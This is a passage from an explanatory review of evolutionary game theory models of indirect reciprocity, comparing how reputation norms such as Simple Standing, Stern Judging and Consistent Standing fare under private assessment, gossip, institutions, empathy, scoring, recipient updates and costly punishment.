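If Ann and Carl tend to agree, Ann's dislike of Bob is a reason to expect that Carl dislikes him too. Two probabilities measure how good a clue it is. Let g₁ be the probability that Carl thinks well of Bob if Ann does, and g₀ the probability that he thinks well of Bob if Ann does not. In terms of the opinion correlation r,

g₁ = h + r(1 − h) and g₀ = (1 − r)h.

Under Simple Standing, Ann's reputation gains from helping only if Carl thinks well of Bob. She should therefore help people she likes and refuse people she dislikes when

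(1 − 2μ)b × g₁ > c and (1 − 2μ)b × g₀ < c.

These are Murase and Hilbe's stability conditions, written in terms of r. If r = 0, g₁ and g₀ are equal and the conditions contradict each other. If r = 1, g₁ is 1 and g₀ is 0, and the conditions reduce to the public-assessment condition, which sets no upper limit on the benefit.

When everyone watches each act and μ = 0.02, g₁ is about 0.98 and g₀ about 0.52. Helping someone she dislikes is then worth about 1.50 to Ann at b = 3, so she should help, but only about 0.75 at b = 1.5, so she should refuse. Simple Standing is stable for benefits between about 1.06 and 2.01 times the cost. As the error rate shrinks, this range approaches 1 < b/c < 2.

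The benefit has a ceiling because a larger benefit makes a good reputation more valuable. About half the observers disapprove when a follower refuses to help somebody, so the more valuable a good reputation is, the more reason the follower has to help anyway and gain their approval.

Random helpers no longer do as well as followers in this setting. When someone refuses a random 4% of recipients, observers disapprove of about 96% of those refusals, compared with 52% of a follower's refusals. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations, followers earned more than random helpers and kept them out of the population.

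Stern Judging has different conditions because Ann also loses her good name by helping someone Carl dislikes. People should help those they like if

(1 − 2μ)b × (2g₁ − 1) > c,

and they should always refuse those they dislike. There is no ceiling. The following table applies both sets of conditions at μ = 0.02.

| Opinion correlation r | Simple Standing: share of good opinions | Simple Standing: stable for b/c | Stern Judging: share of good opinions | Stern Judging: stable for b/c |
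|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | never | 0.50 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.09 to 1.48 | 0.65 | above 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.06 to 2.16 | 0.88 | above 1.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.05 to 4.28 | 0.96 | above 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.04 to 10.7 | 0.98 | above 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.98 | above 1.04 | 0.98 | above 1.04 |

Stern Judging looks like the better norm in the lower rows, but r falls to zero in a population that relies on observation alone, so it never reaches the values in those rows. Something else, such as gossip or a public institution, has to align opinions. The conditions hold whatever the source of the agreement.

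A stable norm can also produce little help. At b/c = 3, Stern Judging becomes stable once r exceeds about 0.18, but only about 60% of opinions are good at that point, so donors refuse to help about two recipients in five.

Murase and Hilbe also simulated norms between Stern Judging and Simple Standing, in which observers approve of help to a bad recipient with a fixed probability between 0 (Stern Judging) and 1 (Simple Standing). When everyone observes each act, even a little tolerance helps considerably. At a probability of about one half, around 90% of opinions are good, and the norm is stable over a wide range of benefits. The upper limit of this range falls as the probability nears 1, because unconditional helpers are rarely judged bad for helping bad recipients. The range also narrows when fewer people observe each act, and it disappears as the number of observers approaches one.

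Murase and Hilbe take these results to suggest that indirect reciprocity works best in small groups, where people's opinions align more readily. This is an extrapolation, since the model doesn't derive a limit on group size. The model's deviants also differ from everyone else only in whom they help, and Murase and Hilbe note that someone who judges others differently might still invade.

### Rivals who judge differently

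Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had studied such rivals in a large population where everybody watches every act. Everyone helps those they consider good and refuses the rest, but people can judge donors by any of the 16 rules based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. For each rule, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated whether a small group using one of the other 15 would earn more than the majority.

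Only three rules can resist all the others. The first is to think badly of everybody, which is stable at any benefit because it amounts to free-riding. The second is Shunning, under which any act toward a bad recipient earns a bad reputation. It is stable only in a narrow range of benefits and does not sustain full cooperation even under public assessment. The third is Simple Standing. This result was the first analytical proof that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable under private assessment with mistakes.

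Stern Judging fails, as do three other rules under which everyone ends up with the same reputation.

Here too, Simple Standing is stable only when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) lies between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit, Image Scoring invades. Its users think badly even of people whose refusals to help were justified, so they refuse more often themselves. When the benefit is small, the cost they save by refusing outweighs the harm to their reputation. Above the upper limit, people who think well of everybody invade. With an error rate of 0.1, Simple Standing resists every rival at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20.

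It can be stable at 3, even though Murase and Hilbe's ceiling is close to 2, because the two models assume different kinds of helpers. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, players who mean to think well of everybody still record some opinions wrongly and refuse to help those people. These refusals fall on people at random, so nearly all observers disapprove. Against these imperfect helpers, the same reputation equations give a ceiling of about 4.4 for an error rate of μ = 0.1 and nearly 14 for μ = 0.02. Smaller error rates widen the range further, as Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found.

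The ceiling stays near 2 against people who help everyone. This is the more demanding test, and it seems fairer, because helping everyone requires no judgement that could go wrong.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, then extended the method to all of the leading eight, with unconditional helpers and free-riders as the rival strategies. Six of these norms consider the donor's own reputation, so the analysis has to track what people think of themselves as well as what others think of them. Simple Standing was again stable when 1 < b/c < 2, in the limit where donors always act as they intend.

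### Which norms take over?

Stability describes a population that already follows a norm. To study whether a population would come to follow one, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran simulations in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Each of the leading eight competed with unconditional helpers and free-riders in a population of 50. The benefit of help was five times its cost, and each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9.

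Observers misperceived 5% of the acts they saw, mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes these perception errors from the assessment errors in the models above. The difference matters when helping and refusing lead to the same judgment under a norm. Simple Standing, for example, counts a donor as good for either action toward a bad recipient, so an observer who misperceives the act still thinks well of the donor.

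At each step of the evolutionary process, one person either tried a random strategy or compared earnings with someone else. The more the other person earned, the more likely the first was to copy their strategy. People tried random strategies so rarely that the whole population nearly always used the same strategy.

The table gives the share of time for which each type prevailed. It also shows how followers of the norm judged each other and free-riders in a separate simulation of 30 followers, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 free-riders. L1 to L8 are the usual labels for the leading eight.

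| Norm | Followers seen as good | Free-riders seen as good | Time: norm prevails | Time: unconditional helpers prevail | Time: free-riders prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88.4% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 56.8% | 10.1% | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3, Simple Standing | 89.8% | 30.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 87.4% | 30.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 65.4% | 42.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
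| L6, Stern Judging | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, Staying | 86.4% | 5.0% | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8, Judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Under L3 to L6, free-riders can earn good reputations by refusing to help one another, just as they can when assessment is public. Once free-riders have taken over, a lone newcomer who follows one of these norms has less than one chance in a thousand of spreading through the population, compared with one in 50 for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

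Under L1 and L7, free-riders cannot regain a good reputation this way, but the population cycles. Unconditional helpers replace the norm's followers, free-riders replace the helpers, and the followers eventually return. L8 prevails half the time but produces no help, because its followers come to think badly of everyone and behave exactly like free-riders.

Consistent Standing is the only norm that does well against both rivals. Like Stern Judging, it gives a donor just one way to earn a good reputation in any situation, so unconditional helpers lose theirs when they help the wrong people. But when two people with bad reputations meet, the donor earns a good one by helping, which makes cooperation easier to restore. However, followers of Consistent Standing often think badly of one another. Even when everyone observed every act, the rate of help in a population of followers fell below 70%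 once observers misperceived more than 5% of acts.

Resistance to these two rivals is also a limited test. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, reports runs in which followers of Consistent Standing faced rivals that differed from them in a single judgement or action. When the benefit was between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost, Consistent Standing resisted both unconditional strategies, but one of these other rivals could still invade. That rival differed only in failing to recognise justified refusal: it judged a good donor to be bad for refusing a bad recipient.

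### Discriminators and unconditional helpers together

Unconditional helpers need not take over completely, because refusing to help free-riders becomes more advantageous as free-riders become more common. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) found that unconditional helpers can coexist with people who refuse free-riders. They simulated 100 people with b = 3 and c = 1. Each person observed an act with probability 0.01, so on average only one person saw it. Intended help failed 3% of the time, and observers recorded 3% of verdicts wrongly.

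Every run started with only discriminators. The next table shows how often free-riders made up less than half the population after 100 generations, and the average rate of help in runs where that rate exceeded one half.

| Norm | Private: free-riders below half | Private: rate of help | Public: free-riders below half | Public: rate of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 72% | 95.9% | 75% | 89.6% |
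| Simple Standing | 77% | 92.6% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Stern Judging | 9% | 50.6% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Shunning | 35% | none above one half | 100% | 55.5% |
| Staying | 97% | 95.2% | 100% | 94.1% |

The strict norms, Stern Judging and Shunning, keep free-riders out well under public assessment but poorly under private assessment. Okada and colleagues report that this remains true even when everybody observes every act. Under Simple Standing and Staying, unconditional helpers enter the population and persist alongside the discriminators. Unconditional helpers also occur under Image Scoring, but the proportions of the two types fluctuate widely.

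The running example shows why such a mixture can hold. With one random observer per act, b = 3 and μ = 0.02, unconditional helpers and discriminators using Simple Standing both earn about 1.978 when discriminators make up about 36% of the population. A rare free-rider earns less, about 1.973, because the unconditional helpers still help it but most of the discriminators do not.

This is consistent with Murase and Hilbe's proof, which concerns a population where everybody follows one norm. In a mixed population, unconditional helpers have better reputations than discriminators, so two observers agree about people slightly more often than they would by chance. If free-riders multiply, their bad reputations increase this agreement much further. Discriminators can then save c by refusing to help free-riders, with little risk to their own reputations, and so gain an advantage.

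The mixture also produces more help than public assessment does. In the example, people help about 99% of the time, compared with 98% when everyone follows Simple Standing and shares one opinion. Okada and colleagues found the same advantage in their simulations when the benefit exceeded about twice the cost and mutations were rare. The extra help comes from people who ignore reputations.

But the free-rider's disadvantage in the example is only about 0.006, so chance can upset the mixture. In Okada and colleagues' longer runs, cooperation eventually collapsed, though it lasted longest under Staying. They attribute the collapses to the two cooperative groups earning nearly the same, which lets their shares of the population drift far by chance.

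Recovery after a collapse is harder under Simple Standing than under Staying. Across various starting mixtures of the three types, populations generally reached cooperation if they began with at least about 40% discriminators under Simple Standing, or at least about 15% under Staying.

### Why Simple Standing wins, loses and ties

Simple Standing is unstable in one of these models, stable within limits in others, and nearly dies out in a simulation. The results differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

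| Study | Who sees each act | Rivals | b/c | Result for Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murase and Hilbe, solitary observation | One random observer | Any action rule | Any | Never strictly stable |
| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 16 assessment rules | Everyone | The other 15 rules | Any | Stable between a floor and a ceiling |
| Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, leading eight | Everyone | Unconditional helpers and free-riders | Any | Stable between 1 and 2 |
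| Okada and colleagues | About one person in 100 | Unconditional helpers and free-riders | 3 | Free-riders below half in 77% of runs |
| Hilbe and colleagues | 90% of bystanders | Unconditional helpers and free-riders | 5 | Prevails 0.5% of the time |

Who observes an act matters most for the first three rows, because a follower's dislike of somebody is a usable clue only when many people see the same act.

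Observation cannot explain the contrast between the last two rows, since people in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation saw far more of each other's acts. The benefit in that simulation was 5, well above the ceiling of about 2, so unconditional helpers invaded. Because new strategies almost never appeared while another was still spreading, discriminators and helpers could not settle into a lasting mixture. Free-riders then replaced the helpers, and Simple Standing could not spread again from a single follower. Okada and colleagues' test was much easier because it began with a full population of discriminators, allowed mixtures and stopped after 100 generations.

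Mixed populations also helped cooperation in Hilbe and colleagues' model when they raised the mutation rate. At a rate of 0.01, followers of L1, Consistent Standing or Staying coexisted with unconditional helpers for long periods, although free-riders still invaded the mixtures with L1 and Staying by chance. The higher rate helped Simple Standing little at b/c = 5, and free-riders continued to dominate.

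Nobody has shown that the mixtures would survive a wider range of rivals. Murase and Hilbe leave this open and mention people who help at random as one possible threat.

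## What brings opinions back into line without punishment?

Ann refused to help Bob, and Carl thinks she is a free-rider because they disagree about Bob. If they talked, they might come to agree about him. Otherwise, Carl could judge Ann by what she thinks of Bob, or Ann could do what Carl would approve of. Carl could also wait for a second bad act before thinking badly of Ann, or he could treat her refusal as evidence against Bob.

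Theorists have modelled all of these remedies. The table shows them applied to Stern Judging, which performs much worse when opinions are private, at μ = 0.02. Opinions are independent before the remedy, except in the last row, where everyone watches every act.

| Remedy | What changes | Share who think well of a follower | Share who think well of a free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
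| Gossip | 80% of people adopt the opinion of one shared source | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Institution | One judge announces every verdict | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Empathy | Observers use the donor's opinion of the recipient 80% of the time | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Pleasing | Donors act on the majority's opinion of the recipient | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Numerical scores | A person with a top score can survive one bad verdict | above 0.99 | 0.02 |
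| Repeated looks | Observers check two acts and forgive one | above 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Random forgiveness | Observers excuse 5% of the acts they would condemn | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Recipient updates | Observers also judge recipients by whether they get help | 0.89 | 0.14 |

### Gossip

Modellers who assume a shared opinion usually justify the assumption by saying that people gossip. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, point out that nobody had worked out how gossip produces agreement, or how much gossip a population needs.

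In one model of gossip, everyone first judges each donor privately, by what the donor did to one randomly chosen recipient. Then people gossip. In one version, each person repeatedly asks a random peer about a donor and adopts the peer's opinion. In the other, each person consults one designated source with probability Q. After the gossip, everyone makes new private judgements, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

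Asking a random peer creates agreement slowly, because it usually just replaces one private opinion with another. Two people are sure to agree only if their opinions trace back to the same person. In a population of N people, two of them pick the same peer in a given round with probability 1/N. After T rounds, the chance that their opinions still have different origins is about e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. With a single source, two people share its opinion if both consult it, which has probability Q². If opinions start out independent, gossip therefore produces an opinion correlation of

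r = 1 − e^(−τ) = Q².

This is why Kawakatsu and colleagues can show that the two kinds of gossip are mathematically equivalent once the amounts are converted. They also derive the smallest amount of gossip that stabilises cooperation. Stability depends on r, as Murase and Hilbe showed, so the running example gives a sense of how large that amount is.

| Norm, b = 3 | Correlation needed | Share who must consult one source | Rounds of asking peers, 100 people |
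|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.18 | 42% | 20 |
| Simple Standing | 0.64 | 80% | 103 |

Simple Standing needs much more gossip because of unconditional helpers, who are harder to keep out when the benefit is large. At b = 5, it needs about 50% more gossip than before, while Stern Judging needs only a little over half as much as before.

The last column grows in proportion to the population. In a town of 1,000, everyone would have to ask a peer about Ann some 200 times between private judgements to make Stern Judging stable. With a single source, only 42% of people need to ask, once each, however large the town is. Casual conversation between random pairs therefore seems a poor justification for assuming a shared opinion in a large population, and a well-connected gossip is a better one.

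In the model, gossip makes people more likely to agree about any one free-rider or unconditional helper, but no more likely to be right, because each group's average reputation stays the same. But it improves followers' reputations, because observers recognise more of their refusals as justified. False gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on whether it is too kind or too harsh and by how much.

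Experiments and field studies cited by Kawakatsu and colleagues find that people cooperate more when they think their peers gossip about them. This supports the idea that gossip promotes cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that gossip works by producing agreement, since people might cooperate more simply because more of their acts become known. The model also lets anyone ask anyone else for an opinion. If people asked only their friends, each circle of friends could settle on its own opinion of Bob, and refusals to cooperate between circles would look as unjustified as before.

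### An institution that announces verdicts

A source that everybody consults is in effect a public institution. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) study an institution that only announces who is good and who is bad. It has one or more members, and each checks one random act by each donor. If enough members approve, the institution tells the whole population that the donor is good.

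With a single judge, the results are the same as under public assessment. A committee makes fewer mistakes. If three judges each err 2% of the time and decide by majority, followers have an undeserved bad reputation about 0.1% of the time instead of 2%.

Somebody has to pay the judges. Under Stern Judging with private opinions, free-riders take over and everyone earns zero. With a judge, each follower earns (b − c)(1 − μ), or 1.96 in the running example. That is the largest tax people would rationally pay, since it would leave them no better off than if everyone refused everyone.

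Taxes create a new way to free-ride. Kessinger and Plotkin let the institution audit people at random and give a bad reputation to anyone who has not paid. Discriminators then refuse to help the evader, at no loss to themselves. People who follow the norm but evade the tax cannot spread if the probability of an audit is greater than the share of the maximum tax that the institution collects. For example, if it collects 10% of the maximum, it has to audit a little more than 10% of the population each round.

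Tax evaders who help whenever they should are a greater threat than those who refuse to help anyone, because refusing already gives people a bad reputation. Even if the institution collects half the maximum and never audits anyone, evaders who refuse everyone cannot invade in the running example as long as b is at least 1.09 times c.

Members of an institution that judges people's behavior can also take bribes in exchange for good reputations. Kessinger and Plotkin find that regular audits of these members can keep bribery from spreading, and they calculate how often the audits are needed. They assume the institution already exists and leave the question of how a population would set one up to political science.

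### Judging by someone else's opinion

Carl can judge whether Ann was right to refuse to help Bob using her opinion of Bob, even if he disagrees with it. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, call this empathy, meaning taking another person's perspective rather than feeling sympathy. In their model, an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E and the observer's own opinion otherwise.

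At E = 1, followers always look consistent, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that the model becomes mathematically equivalent to public assessment. For values in between, the share of good opinions under Stern Judging satisfies

h = (1 − μ) − (1 − E)(1 − 2μ) × 2h(1 − h).

The last term is the damage done by disagreement. Empathy multiplies it by 1 − E, just as an opinion correlation r would multiply it by 1 − r. In this model, empathy therefore has the same effect as agreement, even though people still disagree about Bob as much as before. At b = 3 and μ = 0.02, Stern Judging becomes stable once E exceeds about 0.18, and at E = 0.5 about 88% of opinions are good.

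Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated populations of 100 people in which discriminators, unconditional helpers and free-riders copied one another's strategies according to earnings. As empathy increased, average cooperation rose from nearly none to nearly full. With high empathy, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Image Scoring, but without empathy, Image Scoring produced the most. Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so its judgments are the same whether observers use their own opinion of the recipient or the donor's.

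Would people become empathetic if empathy could itself spread or die out? Under Stern Judging, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found two critical levels of empathy. If intended help never fails, these are the two solutions of

E(1 − E) = (c/b)(1 − c/b) / (1 − 2μ)².

At b = 3 and μ = 0.02, the solutions are 0.41 and 0.59. A population that starts with empathy below 0.41 loses it and free-riders take over, while one that starts above 0.41 moves to 0.59 and stays there. At b = 5, the solutions are 0.22 and 0.78, so empathy can start lower and still survive, and it settles at a higher level. If b is less than about 2.8 times c, there are no solutions and empathy always disappears.

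Empathy stays below 1 because more empathetic people think well of more recipients and help them, which lowers their own payoff. The extra help improves their reputation only with observers who judge by their own opinions, and few people still do that once empathy is widespread. Under Simple Standing, empathy does not last. Unconditional helpers join the discriminators, selection favours less empathy, and eventually free-riders invade.

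A more basic difficulty is that Carl has to know what Ann thinks of Bob. In the model he does, even when Ann is a free-rider whose opinion of Bob had nothing to do with her refusal. Outside the model he would often have to take her word for it, and a free-rider can always claim to think badly of the person she refused. If observers use the donor's professed opinion 80% of the time and never question it, a free-rider who claims to think badly of everyone is in good standing with 79% of them. She earns 2.38 in the running example, compared with 1.94 for an honest follower. Empathy fixes honest disagreement, but it relies on observers having some way to tell whether the donor's stated reason is the real one.

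In *pleasing*, which Krellner and Han proposed in *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes*, the donor instead takes the observers' view. The donor helps Bob if most other people think well of him, whatever the donor's own opinion is.

Under Simple Standing this works very well. At μ = 0.02, nearly everyone thinks well of Bob, so Ann helps him even if she is one of the few who think badly of him. Helping always earns a good name, so 98% of people think well of Ann, and no follower is ever refused. About 96% of people think badly of a free-rider, and nobody helps him. The weak point is again the unconditional helper, who does exactly as well as a follower until there is someone the majority dislikes.

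Pleasing does not keep opinions aligned under Stern Judging in a large population. If Ann pleases the majority by helping Bob, the minority who dislike him think badly of her. Disagreement therefore still builds up until opinions of each person are evenly split and there is no majority to please.

A pleasing donor also needs to find out what other people think before every decision, and then ignore private knowledge. If Ann is the only person who saw Bob refuse a good recipient, she helps him anyway. Helping him protects her reputation but does nothing to discourage him from refusing again.

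### Scores and repeated looks

When reputations can only be good or bad, a single bad verdict can turn a good reputation into a bad one. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Laura Schmid and colleagues instead modeled people who keep numerical scores for one another and help anyone whose score is high enough. They found that such scores correct errors, and they identified four norms that are robust when information is private and unreliable.

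Even a coarse score can bring opinions back into line. Suppose scores run from 0 to 2. An observer adds a point for an act that is good under Stern Judging, subtracts a point for one that is bad, and considers anyone with at least one point good. A follower with a score of 2 loses that good standing only after two bad verdicts with no good one in between. At μ = 0.02, over 99.9% of opinions of followers are good, compared with 50% without scores. Free-riders hardly benefit because nearly all verdicts on them are bad, and only about 2% of observers consider them good.

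Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, reach a similar result by having each observer look at several acts by the same person before judging that person, and tolerate some bad ones. They summarize this as "look twice, forgive once". It requires no gossip, empathy or institution, and it works both for norms like Image Scoring and for norms that consider the recipient.

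The forgiveness is essential. The table shows the share of good opinions in a population of followers at μ = 0.02 when opinions are independent and observers look at one or two random acts.

| Norm | One look | Two looks, both acts must be good | Two looks, one good act is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 |
| Simple Standing | 0.88 | 0.55 | above 0.99 |
| Stern Judging | 0.50 | 0.32 | above 0.99 |

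Under Stern Judging, when observers judge a follower on one act, a small share x of bad opinions roughly doubles each round, as before. Judging on two acts without forgiving either makes this worse, because the follower has two chances to be misunderstood. If observers forgive one bad act out of two, they think badly of a follower only if both acts look bad, which has a probability of about 4x². If x is 0.01, that is 0.0004, so disagreement dies out.

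Michel-Mata and colleagues also let people's rules for combining observations evolve. Selection favoured using several observations and tolerating some bad acts. Even when information was free, people did not usually evolve to use all of it. The results held when people in the same population followed different norms.

Under both remedies, people can gain by free-riding occasionally. In the running example, followers earn 2.00 when everyone looks twice and forgives once. Someone who refuses a random 16% of recipients earns 2.07, because they save c on each refusal and observers so rarely see them refuse twice that 97% still think well of them. Under the three-point score, an occasional free-rider earns 2.05. Tests against people who always help or always refuse cannot detect this problem, because the most successful rival refuses only some of the time. Observers who looked at more acts could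 tolerate a smaller share of refusals, but they would need more information.

### Why random forgiveness does not work

Forgiving one bad act in two helps so much that it raises the question of whether observers could simply be more generous. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of generosity with each of the leading eight norms in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. Under *assessment generosity*, an observer who would otherwise condemn a donor sometimes gives the donor a good reputation. Under *action generosity*, a donor who would otherwise refuse to help a recipient sometimes helps.

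They first looked at reputations in the mixed population that Hilbe and colleagues had used, with L1 as the norm and observers misperceiving 5% of acts.

| Generosity | Followers who think badly of another follower | Followers who think well of a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment, 5% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action, 5% | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity made followers think worse of one another. Even without any misperceptions, it led them to think badly of each other 4.1% of the time, when they would otherwise have agreed perfectly. Because each observer forgives privately, forgiveness can create disagreement just as a mistake would. If Carl forgives a free-rider and Dora does not, Dora's next refusal to help the free-rider looks unjustified to Carl.

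Action generosity avoids this problem because everyone who watches sees Ann help the free-rider, so her generosity does not leave observers with different information. It still gives free-riders help they have not earned.

Schmid and colleagues then let strategies compete under the conditions of Hilbe and colleagues' earlier simulations, with b/c = 5. Under L1, free-riders prevailed 65.8% of the time without generosity, 67.0% with action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Only the Staying norm gained from any generosity. Its share of the time rose from about 24% to 27%, and the best rate of action generosity was about 8%. Consistent Standing remained the most successful norm and did best with no generosity at all. The other five norms failed to evolve with any combination of the two kinds of generosity.

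Generosity does work in simpler settings. In direct reciprocity, people who occasionally help a partner after a refusal can restore cooperation, and a version of Image Scoring in which donors sometimes help people with bad reputations is stable. Schmid and colleagues explain the difference by what a donor loses by helping someone with a bad reputation. Under those simpler rules, the donor loses only c, because helping always improves the donor's reputation. Under some of the leading eight, the donor may also lose reputation with every observer who thinks that bad people should not get help.

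Repeated looks work where assessment generosity fails because they make forgiveness depend on the person's record. A follower with one bad act in two looks is almost certainly the victim of a misunderstanding, while a free-rider nearly always fails both looks. Assessment generosity forgives at random. It excuses the same share of bad verdicts for followers and free-riders, which makes them harder for observers to tell apart.

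### Learning from how others treat someone

In every model so far, observers who see Ann refuse to help Bob revise their opinion of Ann but not of Bob. Yet they can also infer something from her refusal about what she thinks of him. *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, published by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in PNAS in August 2026, presents a model that uses this information. In this model, observers update their opinions of both the donor and the recipient, without exchanging any further information.

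One rule for judging recipients, which Tham and colleagues call *recipient image scoring*, worked especially well. Under this rule, observers judge a person who gets help as good and a person who is refused help as bad. According to Kobe University, the rule keeps disagreements from spreading because people adjust their opinion of somebody to match how others treat that person.

The earlier calculation for Stern Judging shows how strong this effect is when everyone watches. Without recipient updates, the disagreement d between two observers rose to one half. But when Bob has just been a recipient, both observers saw the same thing happen to him, so they disagree about him only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which has probability e = 2μ(1 − μ). Since each person's latest turn is equally likely to have been in either role, d settles at

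d = e / (½ + e),

which is 0.07 at μ = 0.02. About 89% of opinions of followers are then good. At b = 3 a follower earns 1.79, an unconditional helper 1.59 and a free-rider 0.41, so Stern Judging resists both rivals even though nobody gossips and there is no institution.

This depends on many people seeing the same act. If only one random person in a large population sees each act, that observer in effect copies Ann's opinion of Bob, and hardly anyone else does. It is the slow kind of gossip again, and under Stern Judging the share of good opinions stays at one half.

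Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more than a million combinations of norms for those that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. They found 61, all of which included some kind of recipient update, so no norm in the search that judged only donors passed both tests. As the previous section described, Simple Standing is stable under some conditions in other models, so this result doesn't prove that judging donors alone can never work.

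*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) had earlier studied the simpler case of public assessment. It found that updating recipients' reputations can help a population recover from errors more quickly, but that norms that correct errors quickly are stable only when the benefit of help is larger.

Tham and colleagues are more concerned about the person who is refused. Suppose a donor turns Bob away by mistake. If observers judge only donors, Bob's reputation does not change, but under recipient image scoring, nearly everyone who saw the refusal now thinks badly of him. The next donor therefore refuses him too, which seems to confirm the first refusal. They point out that this tendency to judge people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion or bullying, when people treat someone badly only because they see others do it.

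How long this lasts depends on how soon Bob gets a chance to help somebody. If he is a donor as often as a recipient, one mistaken refusal leads on average to about one more refusal before he can restore his reputation. If he is a donor in only one of his turns in ten, it leads to seven or eight more. The rule is therefore hardest on people who have little to give, although they are no more likely than anyone else to be free-riders.

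Tham leaves the question of whether people actually judge recipients this way to future research. She and her colleagues do not think recipient updates make gossip or institutions unnecessary. They suggest that these mechanisms may have evolved together, each removing part of the disagreement.

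## When does costly punishment help if everyone agrees on reputations?

Under the norms described so far, people with a bad reputation are at worst refused help. With costly punishment, Ann gives up α to make Bob lose β, which gives people a stronger reason to keep a good reputation. But each punishment lowers their combined payoff by α + β, whereas refusing to help leaves both payoffs unchanged. When everyone agrees on who is bad, it is fairly easy to work out whether the stronger incentive is worth that loss.

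With three actions and two kinds of recipient, an assessment rule covers six situations, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. A donor has nine possible action rules. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) checked all 576 combinations in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*. Universal refusal is stable under every assessment rule. Only two other action rules can be stable and keep people helping. Donors refuse to help bad recipients under a CD norm and punish them under a CP norm.

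### What a good name is worth

Under a CD norm, a good reputation is worth b, because its owner is a recipient once, on average, before next acting as a donor. Under a CP norm, a recipient with a bad reputation loses β instead of getting nothing, so a good reputation is worth b + β.

Let q = 1 − 2μ be the accuracy of judgement, which ranges from 0, when reputations are random, to 1, when observers make no mistakes. An act that deserves a good reputation instead of a bad one raises the donor's chance of getting a good reputation by q. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, uses this difference to compare the donor's three actions towards each kind of recipient and derive the stability conditions.

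Under a CD norm, the donor must gain by helping a good recipient:

qb > c.

This is the condition from the model without punishment. When punishment is added as a third action and α is less than c, a donor loses less by punishing a good recipient than by helping, so observers must give the donor a bad reputation for that too.

A CP norm has to guard against two temptations. Ann can save c by refusing a good recipient, and she can save α by refusing a bad one. Theorists call people who do the latter *second-order free-riders*, because they help as they should but leave the punishing to others. Observers have to give a bad name for both kinds of refusal, and a good name has to be worth enough:

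q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' analysis, every refusal to help under a stable CP norm earns a bad reputation, even when the recipient's own reputation is bad. Observers can therefore judge a refusal without knowing anything about the recipient, but they still need that knowledge to judge a punishment.

### Stable but wasteful

With b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, the CD norm is stable if q > 0.5, so observers must get fewer than one judgement in four wrong. The CP norm is stable if q > 1/6, which allows about 40% of judgements to be wrong.

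It looks much the better norm until one works out what people earn. Under the best version of either norm, a share 1 − μ of the population has a good name. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, followers of the CD norm earn

(1 − μ)(b − c),

and followers of the CP norm earn

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

| Accuracy q | Wrong judgements, μ | CD norm | CP norm | Universal refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
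| 0.20 | 40% | unstable | −1.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 30% | unstable | −0.65 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0 |

Each punishment reduces the total payoff by 4.5, which cancels the gain from four and a half acts of help. Since everyone in this population follows the norm, people get bad reputations only by mistake, and every punishment falls on someone who did nothing to deserve it. The CP norm yields a higher payoff than universal refusal only when q exceeds 0.636, and at those values the CD norm is stable and yields a higher payoff than CP.

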